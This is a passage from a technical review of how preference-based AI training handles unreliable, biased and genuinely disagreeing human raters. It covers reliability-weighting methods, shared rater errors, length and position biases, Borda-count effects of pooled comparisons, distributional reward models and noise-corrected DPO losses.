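*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumed that developers already knew each rater's coefficient. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) showed how to estimate it from the raters' choices. Suppose one rater picks the better answer of a pair 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time. The logarithms of their odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first rater's coefficient is about four times the second's. Developers can work out this ratio from the choices, but not the overall scale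 of the coefficients. Real people won't give dozens of independent answers to one question, so developers would fit the coefficients and rewards together, over many pairs.

These estimates can also help decide which rater to ask. In simulations of a system recommending research papers, an algorithm that chose which rater to consult learned the rewards much more accurately than one that consulted raters at random. But the choice mattered more than usual in this task, because one of the three raters answered at random, another almost at random, and the third almost never made a mistake.

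All of this is harder when each pair has only one label, as in most preference datasets. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the policy being trained as a second opinion. If the policy gives the rater's choice a probability $p$ of being better, and the rater's labels are correct with probability $\eta$, the chance that this label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

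If the policy gives the rater's choice only a 20% chance, $w$ is 69% for a rater who is 90% reliable and 27% for one who is 60% reliable. In the second case, training mostly pushes towards the answer the rater rejected. The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels and repeats.

Cao and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.7% for ordinary DPO. The method risks giving raters less weight because they contradict the model. If the model already favours confident answers, a rater who catches confident errors will look unreliable. They acknowledge that the method might fail with a badly misaligned starting model, though they didn't see this with the well-trained models they used. They also checked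 that it could recover known reliabilities, but the errors they added were random, so the check doesn't cover a bias that the rater and the model share.

### Hard items and good raters

A rater who receives more difficult pairs can look worse than an equally able colleague. Suppose two raters are both right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. If 80% of the first rater's pairs are easy and 80% of the second's are hard, their overall accuracies are 87% and 63%. Dawid-Skene would attribute this difference to the raters.

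GLAD, an extension of Dawid-Skene that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, gives each rater an ability $a_j$ and each item an ease $e_i$:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ labels item } i \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(a_j\, e_i).$$

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an ease of 1.5, and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. A rater with an ability of 0.5 is right 68% and 51% of the time on the same two items. The better rater's labels should therefore count for much more on the easy item but hardly any more on the hard one.

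This is the same formula as the comparison model, with ease in place of the reward gap. A separate ease term is useful when the gap is large but hard to notice. Estimating it takes several raters per item and several items per rater, since a single wrong label could come from either a hard item or a poor rater. Assigning items at random also helps by spreading the hard ones across raters.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability weight between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the label has no effect on training, and below 0.5 training treats it as reversed. A single label isn't evidence of its own reliability, so its weight has to be estimated from how well it fits the rest of the data.

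A rater's ability can also change over time, which a single score can't capture. Lindner and El-Assady point out that people gain knowledge and that their energy and motivation may vary.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies Dawid-Skene to chatbot training in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

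RGPO first treats each vote as A, B or a tie and estimates the correct label and each rater's error rates. It drops the pairs whose most likely label is a tie. It then gives each remaining pair a training weight that depends on how far the reliable raters agree. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of reliability-weighted votes for each answer, leaving out ties, the weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s) + 1\big), \qquad s = 1 + P_A \log_2 P_A + P_B \log_2 P_B.$$

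Here $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The resulting weights vary less than $s$ does. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, so the contested pair still has 58% as much influence as the unanimous one.

The researchers added RGPO to three training methods and compared results on three benchmark scores, using two base models and two datasets. Scores rose in 32 of the 36 comparisons and fell slightly in the other four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant. The biggest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had trained badly on one of the datasets.

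They also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using DPO, MultiPref and an 8-billion-parameter model. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

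Most of the benefit came from the estimated labels. But those labels also produce more ties, 29% of MultiPref pairs instead of 12%, so RGPO trained on about 19% fewer pairs than ordinary DPO. Some of the gain may come from leaving out contested pairs. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than a filter that removed ratings whose raters said they were unsure, but that filter removed only 4% of ratings. A closer control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split raw votes.

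The other dataset, from HelpSteer2, gives another reason for doubt. It doesn't identify the raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in. They note that ratings differ systematically by position, which suggests that the stand-ins carry some information. But if the third rating comes from different people on different pairs, its estimated reliability doesn't describe any one rater. RGPO still improved most of the scores on this dataset.

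Reliability estimates are also poor for people who gave few labels. In MultiPref, average reliability was 0.65, and Huang and colleagues found that most very low scores belonged to raters with too little data. Developers could pull such scores towards the group average until they collect more labels.

### When raters share a mistake

Dawid-Skene assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so once the correct label is known, one rater's answer gives no further information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption.

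The three raters in the earlier example are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Suppose raters 2 and 3 now always choose the longer answer, which is the better one in 60% of pairs. Their accuracy hasn't changed, and each still agrees with rater 1 on 58% of pairs, but they now agree with each other on every pair. The method therefore estimates that raters 2 and 3 are always right and that rater 1, the best of the three, is right only 58% of the time.

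Knowing the true error rates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten raters follow the length rule and all choose B, while rater 1 chooses A. Treating the ten votes as independent gives B a probability of about 86%. But the ten votes together provide only as much information as one, so A actually has a probability of about 86%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods assuming independence can keep making errors however many judges take part. The paper's alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two vote together, and it did better on three real tasks with AI judges.

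The size of the problem depends on how strongly errors are correlated. If two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two raters have error rates of 10% and 5%, they will both be wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, but this can be as high as 5% if they are not. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured shared errors in pairs of AI judges drawn from 15 models. After they corrected for the judges' tendency to say yes, both judges in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average.

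Gorbett and colleagues can prove that judges share some errors without using an answer key. They ask each judge whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. But judges who consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one pass this test. Developers could do something similar with human raters by showing them the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

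In the example with three raters, the labels would look the same if raters 2 and 3 really were perfect, so no analysis of the votes alone can show whether they are. Testing them on 50 pairs with verified labels would show that they are not, because they would get only about 30 right.

### Measuring and removing systematic biases

Developers who suspect a particular bias can add it to the feedback model. For a comparison with answer A on the left, one version is

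$$P_j(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(\beta_j(r_A - r_B) + c_j + \gamma_j\,(x_A - x_B)\big),$$

where $c_j$ is rater $j$'s preference for the left-hand position, $x$ is a feature such as length, and $\gamma_j$ is the pull of that feature on the rater. After fitting the model, developers use only $r$ to train the policy. This works for position if they shuffle the order. For length or tone, they also need data that separate the feature from quality.

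| Bias | How to measure it | How to model or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Lengthen the weaker answer and ask again | Fit a length term and leave it out of the reward |
| Confidence | Present the same facts in cautious and confident tones | Fit a tone term, or show raters checked facts |
| Agreement with the rater's view | Ask for the rater's view beforehand | Fit an agreement term, or balance the group |
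| Position | Show pairs in both orders | Fit a position term for each rater, or average the two orders |
| Rating habits | Compare raters' scores on the same answers | Rescale the scores, or fit separate cut-points |

**Length.** In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written at three quality levels. The better document was nearly always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers took 300 of the pairs and had the weaker document rewritten to be longer than the best one, and 12 of the lawyers judged the pairs again. Preference for the best document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

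If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, the lawyers' preference for the best document was 50% plus 7 points for quality and 13.3 points for length. The estimate for quality is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points. The rewriting may also have added useful analysis, in which case part of the length effect reflected sound judgement.

Length matters less in some datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines one in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Switching to AI judges won't necessarily reduce the bias towards length, since *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that they favoured longer answers more than people did, by 4.7 percentage points on average.

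Removing the effect of length can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which two such corrections each lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on requests where raters wanted a longer answer.

A confident tone is most misleading when raters can't check the facts. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. Developers could use the same idea to count a rater's vote less on topics the rater doesn't know.

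**Agreement with the rater.** *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preferences. To measure this bias, developers can show the same pair of answers to a factual question to raters with opposing views. If each side prefers the answer it already agreed with, at least one side is following its opinion rather than the facts. Recruiting equal numbers from each side would roughly cancel the effect, but it wouldn't show which answer is true.

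**Position.** A rater's score for a pair can be split into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on order. Suppose a rater scores the left-hand answer 3 points higher when A is on the left and 1 point higher when B is. Half the difference, 1, is A's lead over B on content, and half the sum, 2, is the advantage of being on the left. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used this calculation on an automated evaluator and found that the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges of overall quality saw each pair in both orders and chose whichever answer came first both times in 16.4% of cases, and whichever came second both times in 5.4%. These figures are for AI systems, so developers would need to measure their own raters.

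Huang and colleagues found that some of HelpSteer2's stand-in raters gave higher scores with little variation, while others gave scores that differed more from one answer to the next. A common correction subtracts each rater's average and divides by their standard deviation. After this correction, a 4.6 from someone who averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 equals a 4 from someone who averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. But if the first person received better answers, the correction erases a real difference in quality. Having everyone rate some of the same answers guards against this.

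Ratings of how strongly someone prefers an answer need similar care. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether another rater was more likely to agree with a preference when the original raters had marked it as stronger. It concluded that the ratings were informative, but did not establish that the steps on the scale were equal in size.

### When low weight silences a minority

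Dawid-Skene cannot represent a rater who is right by a different standard. Suppose eight raters prefer short answers and two prefer answers with explanations. All ten apply their standard perfectly, and the two standards favour different answers in half the pairs. The method estimates that the eight are always right and the two are right 50% of the time, so it gives the two raters' votes no weight. If the standards conflict on every pair, the method estimates that the two are never right and counts each of their votes for an answer with an explanation as evidence for the short answer.

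Such errors could affect some social groups more than others. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated rationality may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system that consults only "rational" raters could exclude whole groups. They suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias and setting fairness limits on how raters are selected. Their model assumes that all raters share the same values, so it would treat any difference in values as noise.

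Whether a rater should get a low weight depends partly on why developers consult raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some question, and raters who have authority to decide it. Developers who want raters to apply a written policy have good reason to discount those who depart from it. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, the same discount gives some people's views too little influence. In practice, OpenAI's InstructGPT team selected raters partly by agreement, whereas an Anthropic team in 2022 did not, although it banned a few people whose work was very poor.

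One safeguard is to estimate reliability only from questions that have a correct answer. In the example, the two raters who like explanations would spot a dangerous hot wash as often as anyone else, so their ratings would keep full weight on questions about answer length. Repeat ratings would also show that their choices are stable. To combine the two preferences, developers would still need a model that allows more than one right answer.

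## Keeping real disagreement apart from error

When raters want different things, a reward model with a single score per answer can only capture what share of them prefers each answer. If 80% prefer a short answer and 20% prefer one with an explanation, a Bradley-Terry fit scores the short answer 1.39 higher. The gap would be the same if all the raters had the same mild preference for short answers and picked them 80% of the time.

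The policy trained on that score learns one mix of short and long answers for all users. Suppose it starts out writing both equally often. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 1, it ends up writing short answers 80% of the time. That matches the raters' shares, but users get the long answers at random, whether or not they want them. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the share of short answers rises to 94%, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ long answers almost disappear.

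To find out why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) read 100 randomly chosen examples of disagreement from each of two datasets. Raters often differed over the length and format of an answer and what kind of reader it should serve. For some requests, the choice between answers was a matter of taste. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

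Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often want answers of different lengths, whereas earlier work had described a preference for long answers as a general bias among raters. Removing the effect of length from the reward may therefore erase some people's real preferences along with the bias.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which criterion they had in mind and any random error in their judgement. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. With $n$ answers, the Borda count of answer $a$ is its average chance of beating the others:

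$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ chosen over } b).$$

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. Xing's example of limited attention followed the same rule, but the rule can also produce odd results when raters make no mistakes.

Suppose 60% of raters rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40% rank the medium one first, the long one second and the short one last. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. The medium answer wins only 40% of its comparisons with the short one but all of its comparisons with the long one, so its count is 0.7. The reward model ranks the medium answer first, although a majority prefers the short answer to either alternative.

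That may be a sensible compromise, but the result depends on which answers the developers happened to include. Without the long answer, the short one wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretend to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the medium answer's count drops to 0.4 and their favourite wins.

Their example is an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

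### When noise carries information

The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. Suppose that, out of 100 raters, 60 value answer A 1 unit more than answer B, and 40 value B 10 units more than A. If all the raters always pick the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores A higher, even though A gives the majority only 60 more units of benefit in total and B gives the minority 400 more.

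Now suppose the minority prefers B by only 0.1. A is then better on average, but the choices still split 60 to 40, so no analysis of those choices could distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no deterministic learning method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

The outcome changes if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Majority members have a gap of 1, so they pick A only 73% of the time, and minority members almost never pick it. A's share is 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44%, so the reward model scores B higher, and B also gives more total benefit. The majority's inconsistency shows how little the choice matters to them, though it looks like error. If developers asked every rater the same question many times and kept each person's most common answer, they would remove the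 noise and the reward model would score A higher again.

This only works when the majority's preference is weak. Once the majority's gap exceeds about 1.6, their votes alone give A more than half of the total, and A wins however much the minority would lose. The fit also understates B's lead in the original example, putting it at 0.25 when the true average is 3.4. A rater may also waver because they are tired or the answers are hard to compare, so mixed choices are evidence of a weak preference only if the raters are about equally careful.

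Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds independent random variation from the same distribution to every answer. Ordinary rating mistakes fit this condition better than disagreements over particular answers do.

Regression on numerical ratings would recover how people feel on average, if they report honestly and use the same scale. But it gives the most influence to whoever feels, or claims to feel, most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

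### Predicting a range of rewards

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and uses

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another, the categorical version, spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values.

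The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF. Raters chose the more helpful answer for half of this dataset and the less harmful one for the other half. A reward model trained on the mixture isn't given the criterion behind each choice. The first version attributed 89% of the variation in reward to the answers themselves when trained on helpfulness labels and 77% when trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53% when trained on the mixture. The corresponding figures for the categorical version were 63%, 53% and 41%. These figures are useful for comparing datasets under one version, but they differ too much between versions to support any fixed threshold for "too much" hidden context.

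They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a chatbot's safety training. The cautious score in the table is the reward that the model predicts an answer would exceed 99% of the time.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
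| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ordinary score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a range did worse than the single score until the researchers switched to the cautious method. Caution suits this case because one of the two criteria is safety. On matters of taste, it would penalise any answer that some group dislikes and so favour bland ones.

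A wide range shows that feedback on an answer was inconsistent, but developers still need repeat ratings to tell opposite tastes from guesswork. (The range also differs from uncertainty due to scarce data, which shrinks as labels accumulate.)

### Pinning down the mean and the spread

Comparisons don't fully determine the range either. Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula predicts that 92% of raters choose A. Doubling both means and both standard deviations leaves that prediction unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that no amount of comparison data can remove this ambiguity, or the previously known one, that adding a constant to every mean also leaves predictions unchanged.

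Votes on a single pair also can't show which of the two answers divides opinion, because the prediction stays at 92% whether A's standard deviation is 1.4 and B's is 0.2 or the reverse. Comparing each answer with several others would help narrow this down, but many preference datasets contain only two answers per question.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with a second kind of label, an anchor, which records whether a single answer clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. For an answer with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of judgements that clear bar $k$ is

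$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Two shares give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation. With bars at −1 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If it clears the low bar 98% of the time instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1.

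The method recovered both quantities in a simulation where the anchors came from the same distribution as the simulated raters' judgements. For real data, the researchers used four datasets with several judgements per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM's "raters" are ten reward models. The researchers trained their own reward models on the share of votes for each answer and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a set of human choices from Chatbot Arena. The table shows accuracy for their smallest reward model, which has 1 billion parameters.

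| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | Mean and spread | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 55.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | PPE-P | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 59.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| PersonalLLM | RewardBench | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
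| PersonalLLM | PPE-P | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.8% |

The gains on human choices are small and don't always appear. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, with anchors from a DeepSeek model, scored 58.2% on PPE-P, while Bradley-Terry scored 59.3%.

The anchors for the models in the table came from a stronger reward model, which scores 93.1% on RewardBench. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating that model. Giving the Bradley-Terry model the same extra labels would show how much. None of the experiments used anchors from human raters.

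The judge scored each answer once, and the researchers set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores. One score per answer can't show disagreement, so with these anchors the spread depends on how hard the judge's verdict is to predict from the text. The proof requires anchors that vary as the raters' own judgements do, which means asking several people whether an answer is good enough.

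The trained models were still useful for choosing answers. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of up to 64 candidates, ranking them by a low value in the predicted range gave better results than ranking by the mean. In reinforcement learning, the anchored model stayed stable, while models trained on majority votes or on an unanchored spread soon made the policy worse. Another reward model scored the answers in both tests, so the results do not show that people who disagree with each other would be more satisfied.

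### Scores with more than one peak

A mean and a spread cannot show that half the raters love an answer and half hate it. The ordinal probabilistic reward model, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, can. It gives each answer a probability for every whole score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. The chance that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is

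$$P = \sum_{i > j} p_{\text{chosen}}(i)\, p_{\text{rejected}}(j).$$

An answer that half the raters would score 9 and half would score 1 has the same average as an answer that everyone would score 5. The distribution of scores can have a peak at each end for the first answer, but has one peak in the middle for the second.

Comparisons still don't determine how far apart the peaks are, because an answer with half its probability on 6 and half on 4 would also beat an answer scored 5 half of the time. Training also distorts the scores by pushing chosen answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

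Chen and colleagues give the scores a fixed meaning by labelling 1 to 3 "bad", 4 to 6 "normal" and 7 to 9 "good". These labels cut the calibration error of their 32-billion-parameter model from 10.6% to 5.2%. The model's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 68.5% without the labels and 68.9% with them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-4o. But a single quality label pulls the scores for a contested answer into one band, which makes two peaks less likely.

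These tests compare the scores with one correct ranking or quality level, so they can't show whether two peaks correspond to two groups of people. The method also averages the distribution to produce the final reward, so the answer that some people love and others hate gets a 5, the same as the middling one. A policy trained on that reward learns nothing about the disagreement.

### Several acceptable answers

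Disagreement may also come partly from how the question is asked. Raters who must pick one answer can't say that both are fine. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three AI answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, and to give a reason. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, which covered subjects such as religion, language and work.

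On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing one winner discards answers that are valid from another point of view. For example, Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if the question concerns the Federation of Malaya, and from 1963 if it concerns the formation of Malaysia. The researchers also argue that a forced choice always produces a winner, so developers can end up reporting agreement that the method itself created.

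The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers (65%). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 79% therefore shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that different groups accepted them for different reasons. The written reasons are better evidence of that. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

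Chua and colleagues also report that picking single winners made the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14, although all three answers had similar majority support. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and how the researchers broke those ties could explain much of the lead.

They did not train a reward model, and a scalar reward does not necessarily eliminate the less preferred answer. If two answers have equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps them in their original proportions. But when the penalty weight is low, even a small difference in reward can almost completely remove an acceptable answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, a lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 148.

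### The case for one clear target

Other developers filter out disagreement and have had good results. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small part, following written guidelines and using search engines and AI tools. A reward model trained on the checked labels then helped decide which of the others to keep. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model.

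More data alone didn't produce this gain. In a smaller trial, eight rounds of adding unfiltered pairs raised the average score from 70.0 to 72.2, whereas adding filtered pairs raised it to 79.0. Adding back the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised it to 83.0. When people checked a sample from the later automatic stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of the reversed labels, so most of the reversals probably corrected real errors.

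Liu and colleagues also noticed that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format. A plausible explanation is that labels from people who like short answers cancel labels from people who like long ones, leaving accidental formatting patterns as the best predictor of the remaining labels. The researchers give no figures for this finding and call it under-studied, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that conflicting labels do harm.

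In the same early experiments, researchers recorded what each preference was about before using the pair, which helped avoid the conflict and the irrelevant cues. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' terms, recording the context turns it from hidden context into an input, so developers can keep both preferences without training the model on a contradiction.

Filtering can also remove real disagreement. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, did the human checks, and they discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences and that a single reward model may favour certain kinds of answer. Their benchmarks mostly have one preferred answer per question, so the high scores don't measure the effect on people whose preferences the filter removed or reversed.

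### Whose judgement counts

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to use feedback on subjective values without bias. Every way of combining the feedback gives some people's judgement more weight than others'. The table applies six of these methods to the earlier example, in which 60% of raters prefer A by 1, 40% prefer B by 10, and all choose without noise.

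| Method | Result | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | The larger group of raters |
| Bradley-Terry on pooled choices | A, by a small margin | All raters equally, however much they care |
| Average of reported benefit | B | Those who report the strongest feelings |
| Cautious score | B | Those with the most to lose |
| Dropping contested pairs | No direct evidence | Whoever writes the filter, and the raters of similar pairs |
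| Separate rewards for each group | A for some users, B for others | Each group, as the developers define it |

One argument for filtering labels or taking a vote is that many disputes have a right answer. Raters who prefer a hot wash for a wool jumper are mistaken, and a separate reward for them would encourage advice that ruins their jumpers. Similarly, a personal reward for someone who enjoys flattery would encourage more of it. Group and personal rewards also require a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each group or person.

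The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when no answer is correct for everyone, as with how much detail to include. A single target serves some users badly without improving accuracy, and a larger or more diverse pool of raters doesn't help if training averages their views. Separate rewards for groups with different preferences can give each group what it wants, but they don't settle questions where one decision has to apply to everyone, such as whether a chatbot should help with a request that could harm other people.

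Developers could combine the approaches by filtering out disagreement on questions of fact and keeping it on questions of taste. How they classify a question would then determine whether they treat disagreement about it as error. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI models classed about three quarters of the pairs as objective, but when people checked 500 of the classifications, they accepted only 87%. Refusals are especially hard to classify, because raters may disagree about facts, taste and how much risk to accept.

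## Training on labels that may be wrong

Developers who decide that a disagreement is an error may still not know which label is wrong, and they can seldom afford to have experts check every label. They can train on the labels as they are, change the loss to allow for errors, leave out suspicious labels, or replace them. The best choice depends largely on whether the errors are random or concentrated on particular items.

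### What flips do to the reward

If answer A deserves a reward 2 higher than answer B's and 20% of labels flip, whatever their content, A's recorded share falls from 88% to 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 73%. The reward model then learns a gap of about 1, half the true one. For any flip rate $\varepsilon$,

$$P_{\text{recorded}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P_{\text{clean}} - \tfrac12\right),$$

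so uniform flips below 50% never change which answer wins a comparison.

Large gaps shrink more than small ones. At the same flip rate, a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.3, but a gap of 5 becomes 1.36, and no gap can exceed 1.39, where the model predicts an 80% share. Rescaling the rewards can't undo this, because it would still leave a dangerous answer and a merely clumsy one too close together.

Label flips can reverse a ranking when their rate depends on the item. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0, but A is technical and hard to judge. If 40% of the labels flip when raters compare A with C, and none flip when they compare B with C, then A beats C 59% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons puts A 0.37 above C and B 1 above C, so it ranks B over A. This happens even though no flip rate exceeds 50%, much as limited attention put the middle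 answer first in Xing's example.

### A loss that averages out the flips

If developers know the flip rate and it is the same everywhere, they can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted an older technique for noisy labels to preference training. Let $L(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ be the ordinary loss when the model gives the recorded winner a lead of $g$, so that $L(-g)$ is the loss if the label points the other way. The aim is a new loss $\hat L$ whose average over possible flips equals the loss on the clean label:

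$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(g) + \varepsilon\,\hat L(-g) = L(g),$$
$$\varepsilon\,\hat L(g) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(-g) = L(-g).$$

Multiplying the upper equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the lower one by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

$$\hat L(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(g) - \varepsilon\,L(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the gap is 2 and the flip rate is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.127 if the label is A and 2.127 if it is B. When the clean label is A, the corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is not flipped and 2.79 if it is. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.127, which equals the clean loss. The formula works for a reward model, where $g$ is the gap between two scores, and for DPO, where $g$ comes from the policy's probabilities.

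The ordinary loss can't fall below zero, and its push on the model fades as the gap widens. The corrected loss can become negative without limit, and its push never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here one third. When there are many labels for similar pairs, the pushes from conflicting labels cancel at the right gap. But with one label per pair, a network flexible enough to memorise its data can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap in favour of every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this by assuming that the network's outputs are bounded. In practice, developers would have to limit the scores or stop training early.

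The correction also makes training noisier. In the example, the standard deviation of the loss rises from 0.8 to 1.33. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that training on labels flipped at rate $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as training on clean ones. That is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

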